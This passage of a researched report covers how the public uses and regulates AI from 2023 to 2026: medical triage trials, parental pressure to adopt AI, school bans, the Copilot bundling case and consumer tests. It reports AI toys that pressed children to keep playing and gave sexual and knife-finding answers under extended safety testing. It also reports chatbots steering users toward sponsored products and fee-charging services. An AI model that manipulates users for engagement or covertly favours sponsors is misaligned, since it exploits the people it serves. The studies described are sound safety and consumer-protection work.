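In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI improved such decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 British adults. Some used one of three AI models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home,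 mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

Participants with AI did no better than the others at choosing the right response, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. When the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition. Most of that knowledge failed to reach the user's answer:

| Stage | How often a relevant condition appeared |
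|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 91–99% |
| The conversation between the participant and the model | 66–73% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 35% |

People lost some of the benefit by leaving out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Doctors deal with this by asking questions, because patients often don't know which details matter. The models could also give inconsistent advice. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the AI correctly told one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

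Participants then had trouble recognising good suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, hardly better than picking from the AI's suggestions at random. One participant trusted the AI because it "seemed pretty confident". Someone who can't tell which of two suggestions is right will also find it hard to tell whether a chatbot is good at medicine.

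The participants were not ill, and people in real pain might take more care over the answer or panic. They also used models available from August to October 2024. Later tests have used newer models, but without human users. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement in the newer ones, although models that reason at length before answering had become better at recognising when people could look after themselves. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to questions about breathing problems, but all three made major safety errors, especially in urgent cases.

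In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, including how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* soon evaluated its advice on urgency. According to *CARE-Bench*, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

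Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, concluded that the failures came mainly from the test's format, which made the AI choose one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions. They tested five newer models both in this format and with messages like those a patient would write. The criticism is fair, since patients don't describe their symptoms to chatbots as multiple-choice questions. But Bean and colleagues had found that conversations with real people cause failures too, and a researcher's realistic message may contain details that a patient would leave out.

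Better design can reduce this problem. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation (2026)* describes a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment by asking about their situation and writing a list of questions. In a trial in the Google Health app, 802 American adults used either this chatbot or a plainer one built on the same model. Both the users and the clinicians who reviewed the conversations preferred the first chatbot, which was more structured.

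Users as a group could tell which design was better, but their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings. One possible reason is that most of the conversations were good, leaving few bad ones for either group to notice. Another is that the two groups were judging different things, since patients know best whether an answer dealt with their worries and clinicians whether it was medically sound.

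### Quick and slow feedback

Users can judge an AI tool well when they can check its work soon and without relying on the tool itself. A programmer, for example, can run the code it writes. A free trial is a reasonable way to choose a tool for this kind of work.

Users may also learn about other effects of the same task slowly or not at all. A programmer sees within minutes that the code runs, but may not discover for a year that nobody else can understand it. A student sees that an essay has improved before finding out how much they have learned. A person who asks for advice about a quarrel feels better at once, but may never know how the other person would have responded to an apology. In that case, the quick feedback is worse than none because it makes bad advice seem good.

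Much everyday use of AI falls between tasks where users can easily tell whether it helped and tasks where they can't. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 83% of users looked for information with AI, 55% asked it for practical guidance and 54% used it for writing. A traveller who asks for a museum's opening hours will discover a mistake on arrival, but one who asks about its history probably won't unless they check another source.

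Users learn less from checking a few of a chatbot's answers than they might expect. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its facts wrong. A careful user who checks ten facts has about a 60% chance of finding no mistakes, and could reasonably conclude that the chatbot is reliable. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, the user would have to check about 60 facts. Few people who use a chatbot to save time would check that many.

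Users find it hardest to learn from experience how an AI tool handles rare dangers. Someone may ask a chatbot about dozens of colds and headaches over several years, get sensible advice every time, and come to trust it. That experience shows that the chatbot is good at questions about colds and headaches, but the user may have no evidence about how it handles a heart attack until they have one.

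## Pressure to adopt AI, and decisions by schools and workplaces, 2023–2026

A parent may believe that AI makes teenagers worse at mathematics and still buy it for a daughter whose classmates use it. Better tests of the tool would not solve this problem, because it comes from what other families do. Employees face similar pressure when a manager expects them to use AI. Sellers of ordinary office software have added an AI assistant to subscriptions and raised the price without subscribers asking for either. All of these people may judge AI correctly and still be unable to refuse it without penalty.

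### What parents would pay

In spring 2025, some of the economists behind the TikTok experiment tested this pressure on parents. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain how much they would pay at most for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model, which normally cost $60 and which their teenager could use for schoolwork. A journal version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, followed in 2026.

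One parent in every hundred would receive either the subscription or money. For each of these parents, a computer drew a random bonus. Those who had named a price above the bonus got the subscription, and the others got the bonus. As in the TikTok experiment, parents did best by naming an honest price. A father who valued the subscription at $25 but said $40 would lose $5 if the computer drew $30, because he would get the subscription instead of the bonus. Only about half of the parents answered a test question about these rules correctly, and the researchers excluded the rest.

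Each parent named four prices, for cases in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers used AI. In the main experiment, with 993 Americans, the average offer rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points, from roughly $17 at 20% to $28 at 80%. That is an increase of more than 60%.

The researchers had promised to apply the price each parent named for the case closest to actual use in that parent's state. Actual use was above 70% almost everywhere, so for nearly all parents only the 80% answer could count. The parents did not know this and thought each of the four cases fairly likely, so they still had a reason to answer carefully. But people who name four prices in a row may feel that the prices should differ.

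All the parents in the main experiment read that AI improves writing and language work while students use it. About half also read about a school trial in which students who had used AI scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. These parents expected AI to damage quantitative skills, whereas the others still expected it to improve them. Yet the parents who read about the trial offered only 36 cents less for the subscription, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The warning had a much larger effect on support for a ban. Of the parents who read it, 57% would have preferred that no student use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

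A second experiment, with 999 parents, left out the sentence about AI's benefits. The same warning then cut parents' offers by $4.22, or about 19%, and made those offers depend less on what other teenagers did. So parents respond to a warning when they aren't also told about the benefits. Outside an experiment, they are likely to be told about them, at least by the companies selling AI.

### Why parents buy what they would ban

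Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' position to a prisoner's dilemma. The hockey players had the same problem, because each did better without a helmet but all would have gained from a rule requiring one.

The researchers give no figures for the dilemma, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose a child gets ahead in class if she is the only one using AI, and her parents value this at $25. If she is the only one without it, she falls behind, which they count as a $40 loss. If everybody uses it, nobody gets ahead or falls behind. Using AI also does $10 of damage to a child's long-term skills.

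| | No other children use AI | All other children use AI |
|---|---|---|
| This child uses AI | $15 | −$10 |
| This child goes without | $0 | −$40 |

AI is worth $15 to these parents if nobody else uses it and $30 if everyone does, so they will pay more for it as it spreads. But once all the families have bought it, each is $10 worse off than if none had, even before counting the price. If a warning convinces the parents that the damage to skills is $20, they will expect universal use to leave them $20 worse off, which gives them a stronger reason to support a ban. But AI is still worth $5 to them if nobody else uses it and $20 if everyone does, so they will keep buying it if the price is low enough.

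The main experiment fits this example only partly. In the example, warned parents should still want AI but offer $10 less for it. The real parents hardly lowered their offers. Bursztyn and colleagues explain this by assuming that skills are worth more to a child when other people have them too. If AI is making everyone else less skilled, protecting one child's skills does less good, which can cancel out the effect of the warning. The experiments don't test that assumption. The second experiment, in which offers fell, better fits the simpler version without it.

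The parents' explanations are also some evidence of the dilemma. The researchers asked 458 parents why they let their teenager use AI when they would prefer that no student did. The most common answer, from 20%, was that their child has to keep up with others who use it. But 13% allowed AI only outside schoolwork and another 13% only with limits or supervision, which is consistent with wanting it out of schools. A further 11% said they could not control what their child did.

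### Whether parents were learning from each other

Iowa farmers planted hybrid corn after seeing it do well in a neighbour's field. Parents might likewise take other families' use of AI as a sign that it works, in which case their higher offers would reflect better information rather than pressure. If so, parents who hear that more teenagers use AI should also think better of it and be less keen to ban it, so the researchers checked for both changes.

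In one test, 200 parents imagined that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban differed by only two percentage points between the groups. In another test, the researchers told 674 American parents that either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI. Both figures were true because they came from different samples of earlier answers. Compared with parents who saw the lower figure, those who saw the higher one rated the AI product only 0.18 points better on a ten-point scale, were about as likely to want a ban, and did not consider knowledge of AI significantly more important for their child's future.

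Given these results, learning from other families is unlikely to explain the whole rise in offers, but it could explain part of it. The test with 200 parents was small enough to miss a difference of ten percentage points in either direction. In the larger test, the figures shifted parents' estimates of teenage AI use by only 15 points, whereas the cases in the main experiment differed by up to 60 points.

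### Whether AI harms learning

A ban would get families out of the dilemma only if AI harms the skills they care about. The warning in the experiment came from a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, reported by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a tutoring version that gave hints prepared by teachers, and a third group had only their books and notes.

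The students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, and the students with the tutor did 127% better. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group. Users of the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less, so a student's own impression would have been a poor guide to which version to use. The parents in Bursztyn's experiments read about the harm from the ordinary chatbot but not about the tutor, so their support for a ban may partly reflect an incomplete account of the trial.

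An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Only a randomly chosen group could use AI, and everyone then took a test without it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. That gain, 0.27 standard deviations, would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead.

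The test had only five questions, and the initial gain was about a third of a question per student. The effect on students who used AI may have been larger, since only 68% of those with permission did. Gains tended to be larger among students who already had good grades, so AI could widen the gap between strong and weak students even if it helps on average.

The two trials may have had different results partly because the students used AI differently. Contractor and Reyes classified about half of the AI users as working with the chatbot, mainly by asking it to explain things. These students still had higher test scores a week later. About a third mostly had the chatbot do the work for them. They handed in better essays at first, but this advantage disappeared when they had to write alone. However, the students chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations might have remembered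 more anyway. The students also had a supervisor in the room and received money that depended on their results, which gave them more reason to learn than ordinary homework does.

The wider evidence is limited. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The figures in the prisoner's dilemma above are based on the assumption that AI always damages skills. A student who uses it as a tutor might lose no skills or even gain some, in which case there is no dilemma.

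### Employers who require AI

Some employers have told their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation. Performance reviews would include questions about it, and teams that wanted to hire more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave engineers until the end of the week to start using the AI coding tools the company had bought. He later said that the company had fired some who missed the deadline without a good reason.

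One argument for letting employers decide is that they pay for the tool and the working time, and can compare the output of many employees, which a single programmer cannot do. Some people also turn down help that would benefit them, as participants did in the experiment with simulated AIs. A well-informed manager could correct that mistake by telling them to use the tool.

But this argument only works if managers make the comparison, and it is much easier to count how often staff open a program. The programmers in METR's first trial would have done well on such a count even though AI slowed them down. Requiring staff to use AI also removes evidence the company could have used, because those who find a tool useless can't give it up and have good reason to keep quiet. If they were free to stop and half of a team did so after a month, the manager would have a reason to ask whether the tool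 helps.

The managers may be under pressure too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that companies, like parents, adopt AI for fear of falling behind and could invest too much as a result. Their experiments did not test this.

### AI that comes with the renewal

Microsoft 365 is a subscription to programs such as Word and Excel. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the home versions in Australia and announced higher prices. A Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year, and a Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft twice emailed subscribers on automatic renewal to tell them that they would pay the new price unless they cancelled.

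Subscribers had a third option, a "Classic" plan that kept the old features and price and left out Copilot. The ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, sued Microsoft in October 2025 for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million customers. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, subscribers could reach the Classic plan only by starting to cancel their subscription, after which a later page offered it.

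Suppose a subscriber values the office programs at A$200 a year and Copilot at nothing. The price rise cuts her surplus from A$91 to A$41, but she still renews because that is better than losing Word. Her payment then adds to the revenue from a product with AI, although she values the AI at nothing. If all 2.7 million customers had renewed at the higher prices, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year. The true figure is presumably lower, since some cancelled and others found the Classic plan. No one lost more than A$50 a year, far too little to justify hiring a lawyer, so a regulator was better placed to act than individual customers.

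Individual customers still played an important part. Some discovered the Classic plan while cancelling their subscriptions, and the ACCC says their reports were critical in alerting it to the issue. The ACCC also drew on discussions in online forums such as Reddit.

Ten days after the regulator sued, Microsoft apologised for its unclear pricing and offered refunds, according to InDaily's *Microsoft apologises, offers refunds to nearly 3 million Aussies* (2025). It later contested the case, and *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes its defence. Microsoft admits that the emails did not mention the Classic plan, but argues that people who subscribe to software expect it to change, and that the Classic plan was a temporary offer to customers who were about to leave. It also points to a January 2025 blog post that did mention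 the plan.

Maddocks doubts that these arguments will succeed, because a court will ask what an ordinary customer would have understood from the emails. That seems right. Improving a product may justify charging more for it, but it does not justify not telling customers about a cheaper plan they could still have. As of July 2026, the Federal Court had not ruled.

Regulators elsewhere have responded differently to the same kind of pricing. Italy's competition authority opened an inquiry in June 2026, according to The Munich Eye's *Italian Competition Authority Investigates Microsoft 365 Price Transparency*. Britain's followed on 29 July, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Britain, a Microsoft 365 Personal plan cost £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without. New Zealand's Commerce Commission chose not to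 investigate, according to Consumer NZ, which had complained to it.

If the ACCC wins the Australian case, sellers will have a stronger reason to tell customers about all their options, but customers, rather than the court, will still judge whether Copilot is any good. This remedy suits bundling, where customers don't know all their options. It would do little for parents in the prisoner's dilemma, who know they can refuse but fear what will happen if they do.

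### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and its schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year ban on generative AI for public-school students through eighth grade (about age 14). The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). It has exceptions for disabled students who use assistive technology and for students learning English (Gould, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, 2026). High schools may use AI in limited ways, such as teaching students about the technology. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work.

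The previous mayor's administration had banned AI and then allowed it. In March 2026, Samuels told teachers to be cautious about letting students use it. Samuels reconsidered after thousands of parents signed petitions for a moratorium.

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing benefits for elementary or middle-school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026)). He puts the burden of proof on advocates of the new tool, whereas Mill and Thierer put it on whoever wants to interfere. His approach is easier to defend for children, who don't choose their own lessons, and for a one-year rule. But the evidence of harm at these ages is equally weak, because the Turkish trial involved high-school students and the American one undergraduates.

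Later the same day, Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest school district, confirmed that it had blocked generative AI for all students on district-issued devices for the school year. Before that, students aged 13 or older could use approved AI tools after taking a course on responsible behaviour online, according to K-12 Dive. The elected school board had set up a committee in June to recommend a policy by the following year. District staff announced the block at the committee's first meeting, surprising board members and parents (Dale, 2026). The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, was also surprised but largely agreed with the decision, according to LAist. The district said it would review how schools use AI and what safeguards they need while the block was in place.

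Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that both bans grew out of parents' concerns. But in Rogers's terms they were authority decisions, because a few officials chose for everyone. Thousands of signatures can't show what most families want in a system with about 900,000 students. Harding, Croft and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agency in the Algorithm* that schools have not meaningfully involved most American parents in decisions about AI.

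Schools that did not ban AI often gave little guidance on using it. In a national survey of principals, Campos and Singleton (2026) found that AI use had spread through schools faster than policies and teacher training. A pause lets schools catch up if they use the time to write policies and train teachers.

The bans may be hard to enforce because companies now build AI into many kinds of software, as Microsoft did with Word. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York's officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs but did not say which. The officials had also admitted having little data on how much schools were using AI, so it will be hard to tell what effect the ban has had.

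The bans may also do little to reduce the pressure that Bursztyn and colleagues measured. A block on school devices does not stop a teenager from asking a chatbot for help on a phone at home, and much of the competition is over homework. Families that avoid AI at home could still fall behind those that don't. Teachers could reduce the advantage of using AI at home by basing more of the grade on work students do in class.

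Nobody knows yet how the bans have affected learning. Even next year's test scores will be hard to interpret, because the rules cover every school at once and New York introduced screen time limits along with its ban. If scores rise, officials won't know which rule helped, or whether either did. They could learn more by allowing a tutoring program in 50 randomly chosen middle schools and comparing the results with those of 50 others. Other cities may not wait for such evidence. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

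### The Hollywood writers' contract

Hollywood's screenwriters negotiated their rules on AI through their union. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and then reached an agreement with the alliance that represents the major studios. Of the members who voted, 99% approved it. The contract binds the companies that signed it and the writers they employ.

Under the contract, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, but a writer may use it if the studio agrees. A studio that gives a writer AI-generated material has to say so, and that material does not count as an earlier writer's work. This last rule protects writers' pay as well as their credit. Without it, a studio could have a chatbot produce a weak first script, then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite.

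These terms solve a problem much like that of Mill's factory workers. If some writers had agreed to polish AI scripts for less money, others would have found it hard to hold out for the full fee. A contract that covers everyone removes this pressure by making it safe to refuse. It is a narrower remedy than a ban because individual writers can still use AI.

In 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, the writers had little evidence and acted on a forecast that studios would use AI to cut their pay. The contract's effects are hard to measure, in part because a studio executive could use a chatbot in private and present its ideas as their own. The union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before, but that period included the strike and deep cuts in studio spending, so the figure is almost useless for judging the AI rules. The contract left unresolved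 whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. It ran until 1 May 2026, so the union had to bargain over the protections again within three years.

### A German works council and ChatGPT

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them within a company. By law, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been entitled to consult an outside expert at the employer's expense, which gives employees access to technical judgement that few could afford alone.

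A case in Hamburg showed the limits of these powers. A company let its staff use ChatGPT for work through a web browser and their own private accounts, and published guidelines for its use. The works council asked the labour court to make the company block ChatGPT until the two sides had agreed on rules. In January 2024 the court refused. It reasoned that the company could not use ChatGPT to monitor employees because it could not see what they typed into their private accounts. The court also held that the guidelines concerned how people did their work, which the employer could decide alone.

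Under the ruling, the council's power depends on whether the employer can monitor staff, not on whether the tool makes their work better or worse. An employer that buys company accounts and can see how staff use them therefore probably needs the council's agreement. An employer that has staff use private accounts may not, even though private accounts give it less control over confidential information.

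### Members for whom the tool works

If the Hamburg council had won, employees who found ChatGPT useful would have lost it, at least for a while, because colleagues objected. Every binding group rule risks taking a useful tool away from some members. The students in Contractor and Reyes's trial who used AI to explain difficult ideas would have learned less under the Los Angeles ban.

Suppose that in a class of 30, AI lowers the exam scores of 20 students by 3 points each, because they let it do the work, and raises the scores of the other ten by 5 points each, because they use it as a tutor. A ban would add 60 points to the first group's total and take 50 from the second's. The class would gain 10 points overall, but the ten students who had used AI sensibly would be worse off. Unlike Amish adults, who accepted their church's rules at baptism, a sixth-grader in New York never agreed to the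 school's rules, and few families can change schools to get access to AI.

Exceptions to a ban can reduce the loss. New York's exceptions cover disabled students and those learning English, two groups that schools can identify easily. Schools would find it much harder to identify the students who would use AI as a tutor, and almost any student could claim to be one. A child whose parents can't help with homework or pay for lessons might gain a great deal from an AI tutor, but that need does not qualify the child for an exception. Wealthier families can replace what the school has taken away, so their children may lose the least from the ban.

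Restricting how the tool works may be better than restricting who can use it. In the imaginary class, a tutor that gave hints but withheld answers could let the ten students keep their 5-point gains without the other 20 losing anything. The class total would then be 60 points higher than with unrestricted AI, compared with 10 points higher under a ban. The Turkish trial suggests that such a tutor can avoid the harm, although students who used it did no better on the final exam than students without AI. Teachers also had to prepare the hints, and the tutor would protect students at home only if they did not use an ordinary chatbot instead.

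## Product tests, courts and regulators for AI, 2023–2026

Few teachers have time to test every tutoring program to find those that give hints but not answers, and parents buying a talking toy have the same difficulty. Between 2023 and 2026, consumer organisations, retailers, courts and governments took over some of this work. Some published test results, which buyers could ignore, while others stopped sales.

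### Consumer tests of chatbots

In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health, travel and shopping rights. According to Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, researchers reset the computer between runs so that each started from the same point. Specialists, including staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines, marked every answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility included whether health advice came with a clear warning to consult a doctor.

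One question deliberately misstated the annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, by asking how to invest £25,000 when the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure, and their advice could have led a saver to break the tax rules. A saver who believed the wrong figure would not have noticed the error in the answer.

Which? also surveyed 4,189 British adults. Of those who searched the web with AI, 47% trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. Good experiences may have led frequent users to trust AI more, or people who trust AI may use it more.

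In 2026 Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance and again gave each an overall score out of 100.

| Tool | 40 questions, September 2025 | 15 money questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 |
| Meta AI | 55 | Not tested |

Perplexity fell from first to joint last, but the tests used different questions, so this doesn't show that it got worse. Google objected that 15 questions were too few, and they probably were too few to rank the tools. Suppose luck typically moves a tool's mark on any one question by 20 points. After 15 questions, five equally good tools would be about 12 points apart from best to worst, on average. The actual gap was 8 points. In the first test, which had 40 questions, six equally good tools would be about 8 points apart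 on average. The actual gap was 16 points, which probably reflects a real difference, mainly Meta AI's low score.

The errors are more useful to a reader than the ranking. All five tools gave a fairly accurate explanation of equity release, a way of borrowing against a home. When Which? asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT invented a product, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates and the others failed to find the best ones. The tools did better when the answer was easy to find online, and people can use that pattern to decide which answers to check even after the scores are out of date.

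OpenAI raised a different objection, that ChatGPT gave other results when the company tested it with search switched on. Both sets of results could be right, since a chatbot's answers depend on its settings. But a test with the best settings would reveal little about the answers given to people who keep the default settings.

### How long a test stays valid

A test result can go out of date faster for a chatbot than for a kettle, which works the same way until its maker brings out a new model. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot within weeks and keep the product's name. OpenAI responded to the first Which? test by recommending its latest model, GPT-5, and by the time of the second it was citing GPT-5.5.

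Underwriters Laboratories dealt with changing products by sending inspectors to factories. A tester of chatbots would have to repeat the questions after every update, which soon becomes expensive. The first Which? test produced 228 answers. If a specialist took 15 minutes to mark each one, a round would take 57 hours, and six rounds a year would take about nine weeks of full-time work. The tester would also have to keep some questions secret, because developers could otherwise correct the answers to the published questions and leave similar mistakes elsewhere.

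An AI could do the marking more cheaply, but might not do it fairly. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a paper on AI shopping agents, notes that AI judges are known to favour their own output and are swayed by an answer's length and position. Even an imperfect score can help buyers, as the experiment with simulated AIs showed, but only if it describes the product they are about to use.

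### Toys that talk

In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, included AI toys in its annual safety survey for the first time. For the survey, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys that used chatbots. They could test only three, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, because the fourth would not stay connected to the internet. The researchers checked how the toys handled unsuitable topics, whether the toys pressed children to keep playing, what they recorded and what parents could control. One toy discussed sex at length and introduced ideas the researchers had not brought up. Two sometimes discouraged the researchers from leaving.

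PIRG tested seven toys the next year. A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives at home and explained how to light a match, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A plastic rabbit from Alilo, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers. The safety filters of both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, so a parent who chatted with either toy for five minutes might have heard nothing wrong.

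Bad publicity improved some AI toys. FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys in 2025 after PIRG found that its bear, Kumma, would talk about sex and say where to find knives. In 2026 the bear cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones. Alilo also announced a thorough review after its rabbit failed in 2025, but the rabbit failed again.

Testers can also seem to contradict each other. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" after testing three, including the robot Miko 3. In November PIRG reported that the same robot was less likely than before to protest when a conversation ended, and that parents could turn its chatbot off completely. The robot may have improved in between. The two groups also judged different things, since Common Sense Media rated a whole type of product and PIRG described how particular toys behaved.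 Common Sense Media's rating helps parents decide whether to buy any AI toy, and PIRG's findings help those who have already decided to buy one.

### A shop that checks for its customers

On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children. Many listings promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. By 3 December Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, according to a list from the advocacy group Fairplay in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). Amazon said brands must get its approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Walmart told Giella it blocks children's AI toys that lack the certification it requires.

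A shop's rule protects families who never read a safety report, much as insurers' demand for labelled lamps once protected householders who knew nothing about wiring. It can also take effect within days. However, Amazon has not explained how it will judge the toys. The brands it removed included Miko, whose toy had improved, and Alilo, whose toy had failed twice. Fairplay complained that Amazon had missed a few toys, and eBay had not yet followed Amazon. A parent could therefore still buy a removed toy elsewhere and might not know that Amazon had stopped selling it.

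### Assistants that shop for the buyer

The economist Lionel Page argues in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (Page, 2026) that AI could also help buyers judge products for themselves. Sellers profit from contracts that are hard to compare and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, because customers have limited time and patience. Page cites a study of 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies, in which only 0.1% to 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least one second. An AI assistant could read the whole agreement for each of them. It might also have started to cancel an Australian's Microsoft 365 subscription to check whether Microsoft would offer a cheaper plan.

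The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such assistants "choice engines". *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) argues that they could help people who lack information or who make choices that leave them worse off later. For example, a shopper might be choosing between a £400 fridge that uses £90 of electricity a year and a £500 fridge that uses £50. Over ten years the first costs £1,300 and the second £1,000, but a shopper who looks only at the price tag will pick the first. A choice engine would show both totals and leave the decision to the shopper, who might still prefer the first fridge if they are moving house next year.

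Sunstein's paper *Liberal AI* (2026) connects the idea to Mill's and Hayek's defences of free choice. In a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he says choice engines might nudge or even require people to consider the harms they impose on others. An engine that required this would do more than advise. Someone would have to decide which harms counted and how much, and the shopper could not overrule that decision.

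The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* warns that people may stop overriding a choice engine that is usually right, even though they remain free to do so. Mill similarly worried that people who never judge become worse at judging. So far, shoppers do not seem that deferential. In *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, Broderick (2026) reports research finding that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. Shoppers can often see that a coat is the wrong colour, but they may find it much harder to reject a bad pension.

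### Whom the assistant serves

Sunstein also warns that businesses could use choice engines to exploit the weaknesses the engines are supposed to correct. Suppose the maker of the £400 fridge pays the assistant's owner £30 for each sale. The assistant could truthfully recommend that fridge as the cheapest to buy and leave out the cost of the electricity it uses. This has already happened on a small scale. When Which? asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge for the service as well as to the free government one.

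*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested how well a chatbot could steer shoppers. People can learn to skip ordinary advertisements because they sit apart from other search results, but a chatbot can work the advertiser's product into its advice. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation*, the researchers ran two experiments with 2,012 participants and randomly chose which e-books counted as sponsored. People picked those books substantially more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they appeared in ordinary search results.

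The experiments did not find a significant fall in the number of people who preferred to keep their book rather than take $1. The chatbot influenced the choice, but the evidence does not show that it made people worse off. People may enjoy a randomly sponsored novel as much as the one it displaced, but a loan sponsored in the same way could cost much more than the best one available, and the borrower might not find out for years.

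An assistant without sponsors can still favour some products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) gave different AI models the same assortment of goods and found that the products' market shares varied greatly between models. If one assistant became the default on most phones, an arbitrary preference in that assistant could determine whether a manufacturer succeeds or fails.

Sellers will also react to better-informed buyers. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an AI that has information on how much each consumer will pay for quality. The AI can either suggest two products for the consumer to compare or choose one itself. Letting it choose prevents mistakes in comparing products, but how much consumers gain depends on prices. For example, a kettle might be worth £10 more than its rival, but shoppers notice only half the difference. Its maker can charge £5 extra,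 which leaves the buyer £5 better off. If every shopper's AI accounts for the full difference, the maker can charge almost £10 extra and keep nearly all the gain. Competition from an equally good kettle would push the price back down, so AI assistants help buyers most where there are several good sellers.

### Air Canada's chatbot

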